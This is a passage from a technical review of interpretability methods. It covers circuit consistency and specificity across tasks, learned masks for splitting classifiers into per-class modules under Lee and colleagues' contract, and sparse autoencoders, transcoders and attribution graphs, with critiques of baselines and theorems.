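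The circuit contains no MLP blocks because Wang and colleagues left those intact throughout. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all of them made the model fail. The circuit therefore describes what the heads do while the MLP blocks keep working, which matters when comparing it with circuits that include both heads and MLP blocks.

### Six tasks in five models

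Li and Subramani used automatic methods to test whether circuits are consistent within a task and specific to it. The tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, identifying the indirect object, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, as well as Qwen3 4B.

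They used 1,000 examples for each task. Each example's circuit contained the top 10% of units, and a unit had to appear in half of these circuits to be included in the task's circuit. They measured the effects of ablation on 200 further examples, and ran the whole procedure with EAP-IG and with RelP, once on heads and MLP blocks and once on MLP neurons.

| Units and method | Median reuse across examples | Extra accuracy lost compared with random sets | Specificity gap | Gap under mean ablation |
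|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 56% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 11% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 49% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 50% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The extra loss is a share of the intact model's accuracy, averaged over models and tasks. The ablations set units to zero in every column except the last.

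Circuits of heads and blocks recur from one example to the next, but ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task hardly more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits recur less, but ablating a task's own circuit does clearly more damage than ablating another's. The 3.9% reuse of neurons is still more than chance, because if each example picked a tenth of the neurons at random, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 examples. Neurons recur much less than heads and blocks whether the circuits keep the top 1% or the top 30% of components.

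The small specificity gaps at the coarse level need careful interpretation. Removing the RelP circuits does only slightly more damage than removing random sets, so they have little effect that could be specific to a task. The EAP-IG circuits include much of the model. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit consists of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks and no attention heads. A model without those blocks will fail at almost anything, so the damage isn't specific to addition. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of units, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models.

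For each pair of circuits, they separately ablated the shared core and the exclusive units, limiting both to units that appear in the circuit of every example. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on five of the six tasks. On those five, ablating a task's exclusive units harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. Addition was again the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive units were removed, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

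### How much of the overlap is chance

Li and Subramani attribute the low specificity to overlap between circuits. When EAP-IG finds circuits of heads and blocks, those for different tasks have a Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that the two methods find for the same task have an index of 0.23. Both values look far above the chance level of 0.05.

But that level doesn't account for the large share of MLP blocks in the circuits, so the random sets should have the same numbers of blocks and heads as the real circuits. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, the addition circuit has 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks and the Boolean logic circuit has 21. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 19 blocks on average (24 × 21 / 26). The table shows the results of this calculation for the circuit sizes that Li and Subramani published. The figures are approximate because the published sizes are rounded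 averages.

| Model | Overlap between tasks, EAP-IG | Overlap of matched random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.43 | 0.20 |

In the two Gemma models, the circuits overlap mostly because each one includes nearly all the blocks. In the other three models, they overlap about twice as much as matched random sets, so chance alone doesn't explain the overlap.

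For one task under the two methods, the same calculation gives about 0.19, while the observed value is 0.23. The two methods therefore agree on little beyond how many blocks and heads to include. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to identify which heads and blocks perform a task.

For the same task, the two methods' neuron circuits overlap with an index of 0.16. Chance would give about 0.005, because a typical neuron circuit holds only about 1% of the neurons. A baseline matched by layer would be somewhat higher, but probably nowhere near 0.16. Relative to chance, the two methods agree much better on neurons than on heads and blocks, even though the index for heads and blocks is higher, at 0.23. Neuron circuits for different tasks rarely overlap much, with an index of at most 0.19 in any model, except for those of the two sets of science questions, which reach 0.35 to 0.56.

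### What shared units show

Earlier work took shared units as a sign of a shared algorithm. The main example compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, identifying an indirect object and naming an object's colour. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits and 25 in both, so the reported overlap of 78% is a Jaccard index. Random sets of heads as large as these circuits would have an index of about 4%.

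That study also includes an experiment that gives evidence a count of shared heads could not. GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. The heads that steer attention away from the wrong name in the indirect-object task were active on these questions but gave no useful signal. The researchers forced three of these heads to attend to the wrong colours, along with another head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes, and the heads that copy the answer attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts.

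The study also gives reason not to rely on such counts, since two tasks can apparently share an algorithm without sharing the units that carry it out. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, but several heads in GPT-2 XL still did the same copying job in both tasks.

Li and Subramani object to the inference in the other direction. Circuits of heads and blocks overlap even for tasks as different as addition and science questions, so a shared unit may be one that the model needs for everything. They found that all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B share 17 units, of which 14 are MLP blocks and three are heads. Random sets with the same numbers of blocks would share only about three blocks, so chance does not explain this overlap.

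One of the three heads attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, where it picks out the relevant material. It gives 34% of its attention to the digits in addition, 47% to the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% to the names in the indirect-object task. The third divides its attention between the marker and the prompt. Li and Subramani did not analyse the 14 blocks. They suggest that the blocks store knowledge or turn tokens into a more useful form, but most of the shared core remains unexplained.

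The two studies conflict less than they may seem to, because the earlier one compared only heads, while the shared core in the later one is mostly blocks. A head that finds the relevant words in any prompt would also be a real case of reuse. Li and Subramani do refute the inference from overlap alone to a shared algorithm.

Even a head that matters in two tasks may do something different in each. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave models prompts that state which arrows exist between three points, and asked about one arrow or another. They then added a vector to the activations in an early layer, which made Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B answer about the other arrow while the written question stayed the same. The same heads then responded to a different fact and influenced later units differently.

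They also tested whether knowing the current task helps predict how a later head responds to a change in an earlier one. Compared with using an average over the two tasks, knowing the task reduced the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen. How much a head's role depends on the task therefore seems to vary a lot between models.

Other studies find more separation between tasks, but they use different units or select them differently. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) built circuits from connections for ten tasks in five models. Sums written in digits and in words had similar circuits, while calculating an expression and spelling it out had different ones. They also ran each task with only the connections from another task's circuit intact, and found that arithmetic and linguistic circuits largely did not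 support each other's tasks. Two tasks may need the same MLP block but receive its output through different connections, so comparing connections can reveal differences that comparing blocks would miss.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) selects heads whose output represents the task in words. On average, 73% of a task's selected heads are the same across prompt styles, and they produce the same outputs in each style. Unrelated tasks often use different heads. Selecting heads for a particular function, instead of for their total effect on the answer, can evidently find heads that are both consistent and fairly specific.

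### Choosing the size of the unit

Learned features are the obvious candidate for a unit between the neuron and the MLP block that is both consistent and specific. Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma 2 2B using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a small number of active features. The features behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3%, against 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the intact accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons. The main gain was smaller circuits, which averaged 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons.

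This result is preliminary. It covers one model, and in some layers the features left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The experiment held the unexplained part fixed, so ablating features could not affect it.

Results on the indirect-object task suggest why small units recur so rarely. Ablating the 256 features common to at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which made that name extremely unlikely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between examples. If so, keeping only units that recur across examples would discard the ones that select the name.

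The size of the unit should therefore depend on the purpose. Heads and blocks are suitable for finding out what a model needs across many tasks, and heads are also reasonable for tracing how information moves through a prompt. Both are a poor choice for removing a single ability. Neurons or features are better for that, but ablating them can also harm other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, addition and the multiple-choice tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when the ablated neurons or features belonged to another task. To explain a particular answer, it makes more sense to extract a circuit for that one example than to rely on the units shared across examples of its task.

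A circuit could also keep attention heads whole and split only the MLP blocks into neurons. Whole MLP blocks cause most of the overlap, and neuron circuits leave out the heads, which do the copying in the indirect-object task. Mixed circuits would avoid both problems, but Li and Subramani did not test them.

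## One subnetwork per class or subtask, found with learned masks

Researchers can find a subnetwork for each job, such as recognising one class of images, by training a separate mask for it. A mask is a list of zeros and ones in which a one keeps a unit and a zero removes it. Researchers freeze the network's weights and learn the mask by gradient descent, whereas a typical circuit search scores each unit on the intact network and keeps the units with the highest scores. The subnetworks for different jobs may overlap.

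### How gradient descent learns a mask

Every unit *i* has an adjustable number, its mask logit *λ*ᵢ. The sigmoid function *σ* converts the logit into a value between 0 and 1, and the unit stays on if that value exceeds one half:

*σ*(*λ*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*λ*))

*m*ᵢ = 1 if *σ*(*λ*ᵢ) > 0.5, otherwise 0

The network then multiplies the unit's activation by *m*ᵢ. A tiny change in a logit almost never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot adjust the logits directly. The straight-through estimator solves this by using the zeros and ones to compute the network's output, but calculating the gradient as if the mask were the smooth value *σ*(*λ*ᵢ).

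Training would have little reason to switch units off if it only had to do the task well, so the loss includes a sparsity penalty:

loss = task loss + *β* · Σ *σ*(*λ*ᵢ)

The gradient for one logit is then

*σ*(*λ*ᵢ) · (1 − *σ*(*λ*ᵢ)) · (∂(task loss)/∂*m*ᵢ + *β*)

The constant *β* sets how strongly a unit must help reduce the task loss to be kept. Suppose *β* is 0.1. If the derivative of the task loss is −0.3, the bracket comes to −0.2 and gradient descent raises the logit. If the derivative is only −0.05, the bracket comes to +0.05 and the logit falls until it drops below zero and the unit switches off. The unit can return later because the estimator keeps computing a gradient for it.

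Learned masks can handle backup neurons because training adjusts all the logits together. If two neurons are interchangeable, testing units one at a time would miss both, because removing either one changes nothing. Once a mask has dropped one, however, the task depends on the other, so training will keep it. Which one is kept is arbitrary and might change with the random seed.

### Earlier work on classes and subroutines

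Software engineers did much of the early work on splitting classifiers by class. Adding or removing a class normally means changing the training data and retraining the network. In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split networks trained on four collections of small images, including handwritten digits and clothing, into one module per class. They could then combine modules into a new classifier, or replace one module with another, without retraining. The combined networks were at least as accurate as ordinary ones.

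*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) describes finding these modules without learned masks, by running inputs through the network to identify the nodes and connections involved in one class. A module built only from inputs of its own class would assign every input to that class, because nothing in it represents the alternatives. The method therefore adds roughly as many inputs from the other classes. With 200 classes and 1,000 inputs from the module's own class, it adds five from each of the other 199. It then reduces the output to a yes-or-no answer and prunes inactive nodes.

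*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) extends this approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and uses the Jaccard index to check that modules do not just copy the original model. Translation quality in the recombined models rose by 0.10% on average in one variant and fell by 0.2% in the other. The same laboratory's overview, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), notes that an extra module can add a language to a translation model.

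Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, learned a mask over individual weights for each class. They gave each weight a score, kept the top *k*% and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. To classify a subset of the classes, they took the union of those classes' masks. If each of ten classes kept 10% of the weights, the union of all ten masks would contain about 65% of the network if the weights were chosen at random, but only 10% if every class kept the same ones.

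Kingetsu and colleagues therefore want their modules to overlap. They start every mask from the same scores and penalize deviation from the modules' average scores in the previous round of training. They count a high Jaccard index between modules as a success, whereas the recurrent-network study wants a low one between each module and the full model. Both choices make sense, because sharing weights between modules makes a recombined network smaller, while a module that copies the whole network isn't useful.

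An accurate module found by Kingetsu and colleagues' method need not be a part that the network already used. The method builds on studies in which masks alone turned networks with random weights into good classifiers. Those networks had learned nothing, so the masks created the ability by selecting a useful combination of weights. A mask over a trained network may do some of the same, and one could estimate how much by training masks on an untrained network of the same architecture and comparing the results. The modules also contain an additional trained layer that converts the original scores for all classes into one yes-or-no answer. This layer can make a module better at its class than the original network, which is useful to an engineer but makes the module less faithful to the original network.

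Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained binary masks to find the weights responsible for particular subtasks, and concluded that common networks fail to reuse submodules. A network that doesn't reuse a submodule has to learn the same subtask again wherever it occurs.

*Break It Down* (2023) examines whether a network solves a task by combining separate subroutines or by matching inputs to learned templates. It trains masks over frozen weights, penalizing the number of weights kept, and then tests each subnetwork in two ways. The subnetwork should perform its subroutine when run alone, and removing it from the full network should leave the other subroutine working. Subnetworks in the vision and language models often passed, which is evidence of specificity as well as faithfulness. Studies that learn masks for classes rarely run the second test.

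### Lee and colleagues' contract

Lee and colleagues set out in advance what a successful split must achieve. They consider classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the class with the highest. The decision boundary is where the two highest scores are equal. A decomposition consists of one component per class and a rule for combining their scores. It satisfies the contract if it meets conditions set by four numbers:

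| Number | What it controls | Value in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| *τ* | How close to the decision boundary an input must be to count | The 20% of inputs with the smallest margins |
| *ε* | The highest permitted rate of disagreement with the original on those inputs | 0.1 |
| *γ* | The highest permitted Jaccard index between any two components | 0.5 |
| *η* | The smallest share of the network that each component must leave out | 0.3 |

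Written out, the condition on disagreement is

Pr[decomposed prediction ≠ original prediction | *x* is within *τ* of the boundary] ≤ *ε*

The margin in the table is the gap between the two highest scores. It replaces the distance *τ* because nobody can compute the exact distance to the boundary of a large network.

A theorem extends the guarantee to all inputs. If disagreement away from the boundary affects at most a fraction *δ* of inputs, the total rate of disagreement is at most *ε* + *δ*. The proof adds the rates of the two kinds of disagreement. The contract doesn't limit *δ*, so the theorem has to assume a bound on it, which would be the hardest part to guarantee.

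The experiments show how much this assumption matters. A disagreement rate of 0.052 on the 20% of inputs near the boundary amounts to about 1% of all inputs. The contract doesn't cover the other 80%, so it allows a total disagreement rate of up to 81%. The actual rate is probably far lower, because the original network classifies those other inputs by a clear margin. But each component has lost half its units, which could change even clear decisions. Counting disagreements over the entire test set would give the actual rate.

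Another theorem is mostly a restatement of the contract's conditions. Its new result is that the two models' tables of predicted and true classes differ by at most 2*ε* in total, because each disagreement changes at most two entries.

### The four stages

The procedure, called SAVED, begins by making one component for each class. Each component is a complete copy of the network that compares the score for its own class with the highest score among the others. The combined model chooses the class whose component gives its own class the highest score. Its predictions match the original network's because every component is still complete.

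SAVED then generates inputs close to the boundary. A gradient-based attack changes an input until the prediction flips, but it may overshoot the boundary. SAVED therefore checks the class of the midpoint between the original input and the changed one, and keeps the half of the interval in which the prediction flips. Repeating this ten times shrinks the interval by a factor of about a thousand. SAVED adds the resulting inputs to the ordinary data.

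In the third stage, SAVED learns a mask for each component while the weights stay frozen. The loss combines errors on the boundary data with a sparsity penalty, and the target is to remove half the units. Lee and colleagues mask whole neurons or channels because they find masks over single weights tend to overlap heavily.

Removing a channel reduces the number of inputs to the next layer, so a further step trims the adjoining weights to fit. In networks with skip connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, the masks of the connected layers also have to match. Transformers often don't need these adjustments, because the neurons inside an MLP block connect to the rest of the network only through that block's own weights.

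The last stage measures disagreement, overlap and size. A decomposition passes only if it meets every condition at once.

### One pass in four

Lee and colleagues tested BERT-small, a small language transformer, on DBPedia-14, which has 14 categories of encyclopedia entry, and AG News, which has four categories of news story. On DBPedia-14, they also compared learned masks with two pruning methods. One, Wanda, ranks weights using their size and the activations they receive. The other ranks units by mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation contains about the class. All methods removed half of the network.

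| Dataset and method | Disagreement near the boundary | Highest overlap | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14, learned masks with equal starting logits | 0.052 | 0.363 | Met |
| DBPedia-14, learned masks with logits based on weight size | 0.127 | 0.922 | Not met |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on single weights | 0.010 | 0.994 | Not met |
| DBPedia-14, Wanda on whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 | Not met |
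| DBPedia-14, mutual information on whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 | Not met |
| AG News, learned masks with equal starting logits | 0.213 | 0.395 | Not met |

Wanda on single weights preserves behaviour best, but every class ends up with almost the same subnetwork. This confirms that low disagreement alone doesn't show that a split is useful. Wanda selects weights that matter in general, and nothing in the method favours different weights for different classes, so the result doesn't show that a faithful split into single weights must overlap. Removing half of the weights changed only 1% of the predictions near the boundary, which shows a lot of redundancy.

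The successful decomposition looks weaker when its components are examined separately. The component for one class disagreed with the original on only 1.7% of inputs near the boundary, and the median component on 6.8%, but the worst disagreed on 50.7%, about the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. The combined model still passes because the other components can compensate, and the contract applies only to the combined model. An engineer who reused the worst component in another program would not have that protection.

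On AG News, all four components did poorly, with disagreement between 18% and 31%. Lee and colleagues suggest that with fewer classes, each component has to represent a broader range of content with the same number of units. They acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways, including vocabulary and subject, so only a controlled study could identify the cause.

The way they select boundary inputs may contribute too. They take the fifth of inputs with the smallest margins on each dataset, however large those margins are. On an easy dataset, that fifth may include many inputs that the network classifies with confidence, so the same setting can be a stricter test on one dataset than on another.

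The image tests used ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Every configuration failed. Masks over whole units kept overlap below the limit but changed too many predictions, though DeiT did better than ResNet. Masks over single weights could preserve the predictions only if they overlapped almost completely.

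Lee and colleagues report these image results only as pass or fail, without the disagreement rates and overlaps, so it is unclear whether DeiT exceeded the limit of 0.1 slightly or several times over. They have released their code and 1.3 gigabytes of saved models, which others might use to recalculate the figures.

The verdicts also depend on the limits. Both text results would pass at an *ε* of 0.25, even after allowing for sampling error, and would fail at 0.05.

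### Overlap close to the chance level

Lee and colleagues do not compare their overlaps with chance, and doing so makes the successful case look less impressive. Two random halves of a network have an expected overlap index of 0.33, so they would usually stay under a limit of 0.5. Random masks stay under it on average as long as they keep less than two thirds of the network. Meeting the limit is therefore weak evidence about how a network organises its classes.

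At the observed maximum of 0.363, two equal-sized components share 53% of their units, compared with 50% for random halves. On AG News, the most similar pair shares 57%.

The index could hardly have been much lower. When fourteen components each keep half of the network, the average unit belongs to seven of them. The average overlap is smallest when every unit belongs to exactly seven components, and therefore to 21 of the 91 possible pairs. The average pair then shares 21/91 of the network, which corresponds to an index of 0.30. Random selection already comes close to this minimum.

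Overlap near the chance level has at least two possible explanations. Each class may depend on its own units, with no systematic relation to the units of other classes. Or the network may be so redundant that many different halves would work, and accidents of training determine which half each mask keeps. Two masks might then overlap little even though they preserve different copies of the same mechanism.

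Repeating the training with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations. If a class depends on particular units, two masks for that class should overlap much more than masks for different classes. *Break It Down* makes a similar comparison, measuring overlap within and between subroutines. Random masks of the same size would be another useful baseline, since Lee and colleagues compare their masks only with other pruning and decomposition methods.

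*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* uses a test that needs no fixed cutoff. It groups tasks into domains, subtracts the average overlap between domains from the average overlap within them, and shuffles the domain labels 10,000 times to estimate how often a difference that large arises by chance. It also checks whether the same pairs of tasks overlap most in different models. For DBPedia-14, one could test whether the masks for athletes, artists and office holders share more units with each other than with the mask for plants. A positive result would be much better evidence of meaningful structure than an index below 0.5.

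The contract also omits specificity, which a researcher could test by removing the units that only one component uses and checking whether the original network gets worse mainly at that component's class. If each of fourteen components used a random half of the units, only about one unit in 1,200 would belong to exactly one component, so there might be almost nothing to remove. Much smaller components would make the test more practical, if they could still meet the condition on disagreement.

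The components' size also limits their practical value. Fourteen half-size components contain seven times as many units as the original network, counting every copy. If the work of verifying a network grew with the cube of its size, verifying one component would take an eighth as much work as verifying the whole network, but verifying all fourteen separately would take 1.75 times as much. Splitting would save work only if the work grew faster than that, or if engineers needed to check just a few components.

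### What the sampling theorem covers

A third theorem is supposed to connect the measured disagreement to the true disagreement near the boundary. With probability 1 − *δ*, where *δ* now stands for the chance that the bound fails, it says that the two differ by no more than

√( ln(2/*δ*) / (2|*S*|) )

Here *S* is the dataset. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the difference between a sample average and the average of the population it was drawn from. But the theorem compares averages over two different populations, since the true value is averaged over inputs within a given distance of the boundary and the measured value over inputs with small margins.

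An input with a small margin can still be far from the boundary, because scores can change slowly as the input moves. Suppose two inputs have a margin of 1, but the first margin shrinks by 10 for each unit of distance and the second by 0.5. The boundary is then 0.1 away from the first input and 2 away from the second. A distance limit of *τ* = 1 would include only the first input, while a limit on the margin would include both or neither. Collecting more data would not remove this discrepancy. The theorem would need another assumption linking margins to distances, such as limits on how quickly the scores can change.

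The formula also uses the size of the whole dataset, when it should use the number of low-margin inputs, because the measured rate is an average over only those inputs. The reported corrections of 0.0115 for DBPedia-14 and 0.035 for AG News correspond to about 14,000 and about 1,520 inputs, a fifth of each dataset's standard test set. The calculation therefore seems to have used the right number even though the theorem doesn't.

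Hoeffding's inequality also requires that the inputs in the sample weren't used to choose the masks. SAVED, as written, uses the same dataset to learn the masks and to evaluate them. If the experiments used separate data, the correction is valid for low-margin inputs. In that case, sampling error doesn't put either verdict in doubt, since the corrected rate for DBPedia-14 is 0.064, below 0.1, and the rate for AG News exceeds 0.1 by much more than its correction.

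### Whether architecture explains the failures

Lee and colleagues conclude that decomposability depends on architecture. They think language transformers keep information about each class in separate units, while vision models spread it over units that many classes share. This would explain the trade-off in the vision models between preserving behaviour and reducing overlap.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture. DeiT is a transformer, so the split between success and failure doesn't match the one between transformers and convolutional networks. Both vision models classify the same set of photographs, and both language results come from one small model, so the type of data changes together with the model. BERT failed on one of its two datasets, so even the claim about language transformers depends on a single success.

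Running similar transformers on several text and image datasets, with similar numbers of classes and similar accuracy, would separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. A convolutional network trained on text would also help.

A simpler control would be to compress each network without dividing it, by learning a single mask that removes half of the units while preserving the predictions for all classes. If ResNet-34 still failed, the obstacle would be the loss of half its units, and we would learn little about whether its classes are separable. If the single mask succeeded while separate masks failed, the evidence that the classes are entangled would be much stronger.

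Lee and colleagues also attribute the outcome to the network's representations rather than the decomposition method. Their own results on DBPedia-14 suggest that the method matters too, since changing only the starting values of the mask logits turned a pass into a failure on both disagreement and overlap. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that no suitable decomposition exists, and another way of learning masks might find one for the vision models. Still, they varied the starting values, the sparsity and the type of mask on those models without success, which makes the failures more informative than a single failed run.

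## Parts made of learned features

A mask can keep or remove a neuron, but if the neuron responds to both cats and cars, the mask can't separate the two responses. Researchers can instead train a second, wider network to reproduce activations of the first and use its hidden units as the parts. Each unit is a feature, a direction in activation space that ideally represents one property of the input. The set of features is called a dictionary.

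### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes in the activations *x* at one place in a network, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, and tries to output the same numbers using only a few features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form, which with a ReLU encoder is

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

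loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first line computes how active each feature is, and the second adds up the feature directions *d*, weighted by those activities. The loss combines the squared error with a penalty on activity, so a feature stays at zero unless activating it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features. Dictionaries are much larger than the layers they describe. Korznikov and colleagues use 73,728 features for a layer of Gemma 2 2B, which is 32 times its width.

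Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the feature for cars has the direction (0.6, 0.8) while the feature for dogs has the direction (0.8, 0.6). An activation of (3, 4) is then five units of the car feature, and (8, 6) is ten units of the dog feature. Both features use both neurons, so their Jaccard index is 1, but most pictures activate only one of the features. Real features tend to have some weight on most neurons, so a cap on overlap like Lee and colleagues' would reject almost any dictionary. The loss penalizes feature activity but not shared neurons, which makes this a method built around minimality.

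### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain, but not how the network computes with them. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between a feature before an MLP block and a feature after it. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input through a single layer of sparse features. Its loss is the same as a sparse autoencoder's, except that the target is the block's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied the method to GPT-2 small's "greater-than" circuit.

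| Method | Takes in | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP block | That block's output |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The output of every MLP block, from features at that layer and earlier ones |

The cross-layer version comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones, with a separate direction for each. If *a*(*k*) lists the feature activations at layer *k* and *D*(*k*→*l*) holds their directions for layer *l*, the predicted output is

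*ŷ*(*l*) = *D*(1→*l*)*a*(1) + *D*(2→*l*)*a*(2) + … + *D*(*l*→*l*)*a*(*l*)

The loss adds up the squared errors of all layers and a sparsity term for every feature *i*:

*λ* · tanh(*c* · ‖*D*ᵢ‖ · *a*ᵢ)

Here *D*ᵢ is all of the feature's output directions joined into one vector. Tanh levels off at 1, so the term roughly counts active features instead of summing their strengths.

Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest dictionaries, an average of 88 features are active per token for the research model (fewer than one in 100,000) and 235 for Haiku.

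### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt into a circuit. To build it, researchers replace the MLP blocks with transcoders, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run on that prompt, and add back the transcoders' error at each layer. As Barez and colleagues explain, this local replacement model can match the original's activations exactly. Adding back the errors guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are accurate.

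With so much frozen, features affect each other linearly. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

edge = *a*ₛ · *w*ₛₜ

where *w*ₛₜ sums every path from what *s* writes to what *t* reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input. If one source contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, another contributes −0.5 and the correction terms contribute 0.7, the target receives 2.2, and about a third of that has no explanation.

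Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and then group related features by hand into supernodes. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" and run through features that promote each word's first letter. Grouping features by hand is laborious, but a language model may be able to do it. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave a language model the feature descriptions for 100 questions about capitals that need an intermediate step, and it produced a supernode for that step in 97 of them.

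*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in case studies that include planning, refusals and hallucinations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for building such graphs on open models. Training also takes less compute than it did. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight GPUs.

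The graphs miss a lot when attention matters, because the method takes attention patterns as given. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text after "(b)". It did not show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, because that happens in the attention patterns. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although the suppression of a "can't answer" feature may be what makes a model hallucinate.

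### How much of the network survives replacement

A stricter test of faithfulness is to run the transcoders on their own, without the corrections or the freezing. The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%, but the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only 50% of prompts. Errors in early layers feed into later ones. The prompts were also fairly hard, since Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the model answers correctly with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%.

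Replacements do much better on easier prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched the original 98.7% of the time on prompts written for the study's own task. Replacing fewer layers also helps. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that a vision transformer's accuracy stayed close to normal when only late layers were replaced, but was worse when the replacement covered all layers and all image patches. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLP blocks of an image generator, the pictures kept their composition and style, but textures and small objects changed.

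Learned features can reproduce the difference between two models more easily than they can reproduce a whole model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains features only on the difference between a reasoning model and its base model. The base model alone disagrees with the reasoning model on 39.2% of next tokens. Adapters with an average of ten active features cut this to 9.2%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of the MLP blocks.

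The unexplained remainder is larger on some inputs than others. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the attribution graph could not show where the refusal came from. This is a problem for using attribution graphs in safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

Low reconstruction error is also weak evidence that the learned features are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

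On real activations, autoencoders whose features had to stay random or nearly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normally trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model, against 0.72. One of these baselines was only partly random. Each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value, which still let it reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). The comparison shows that the usual scores hardly reward finding better features, but it doesn't prove that trained features are arbitrary.

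### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, general features tend to split into specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the dictionary grew. A smaller dictionary would have more general features but capture less of the computation.

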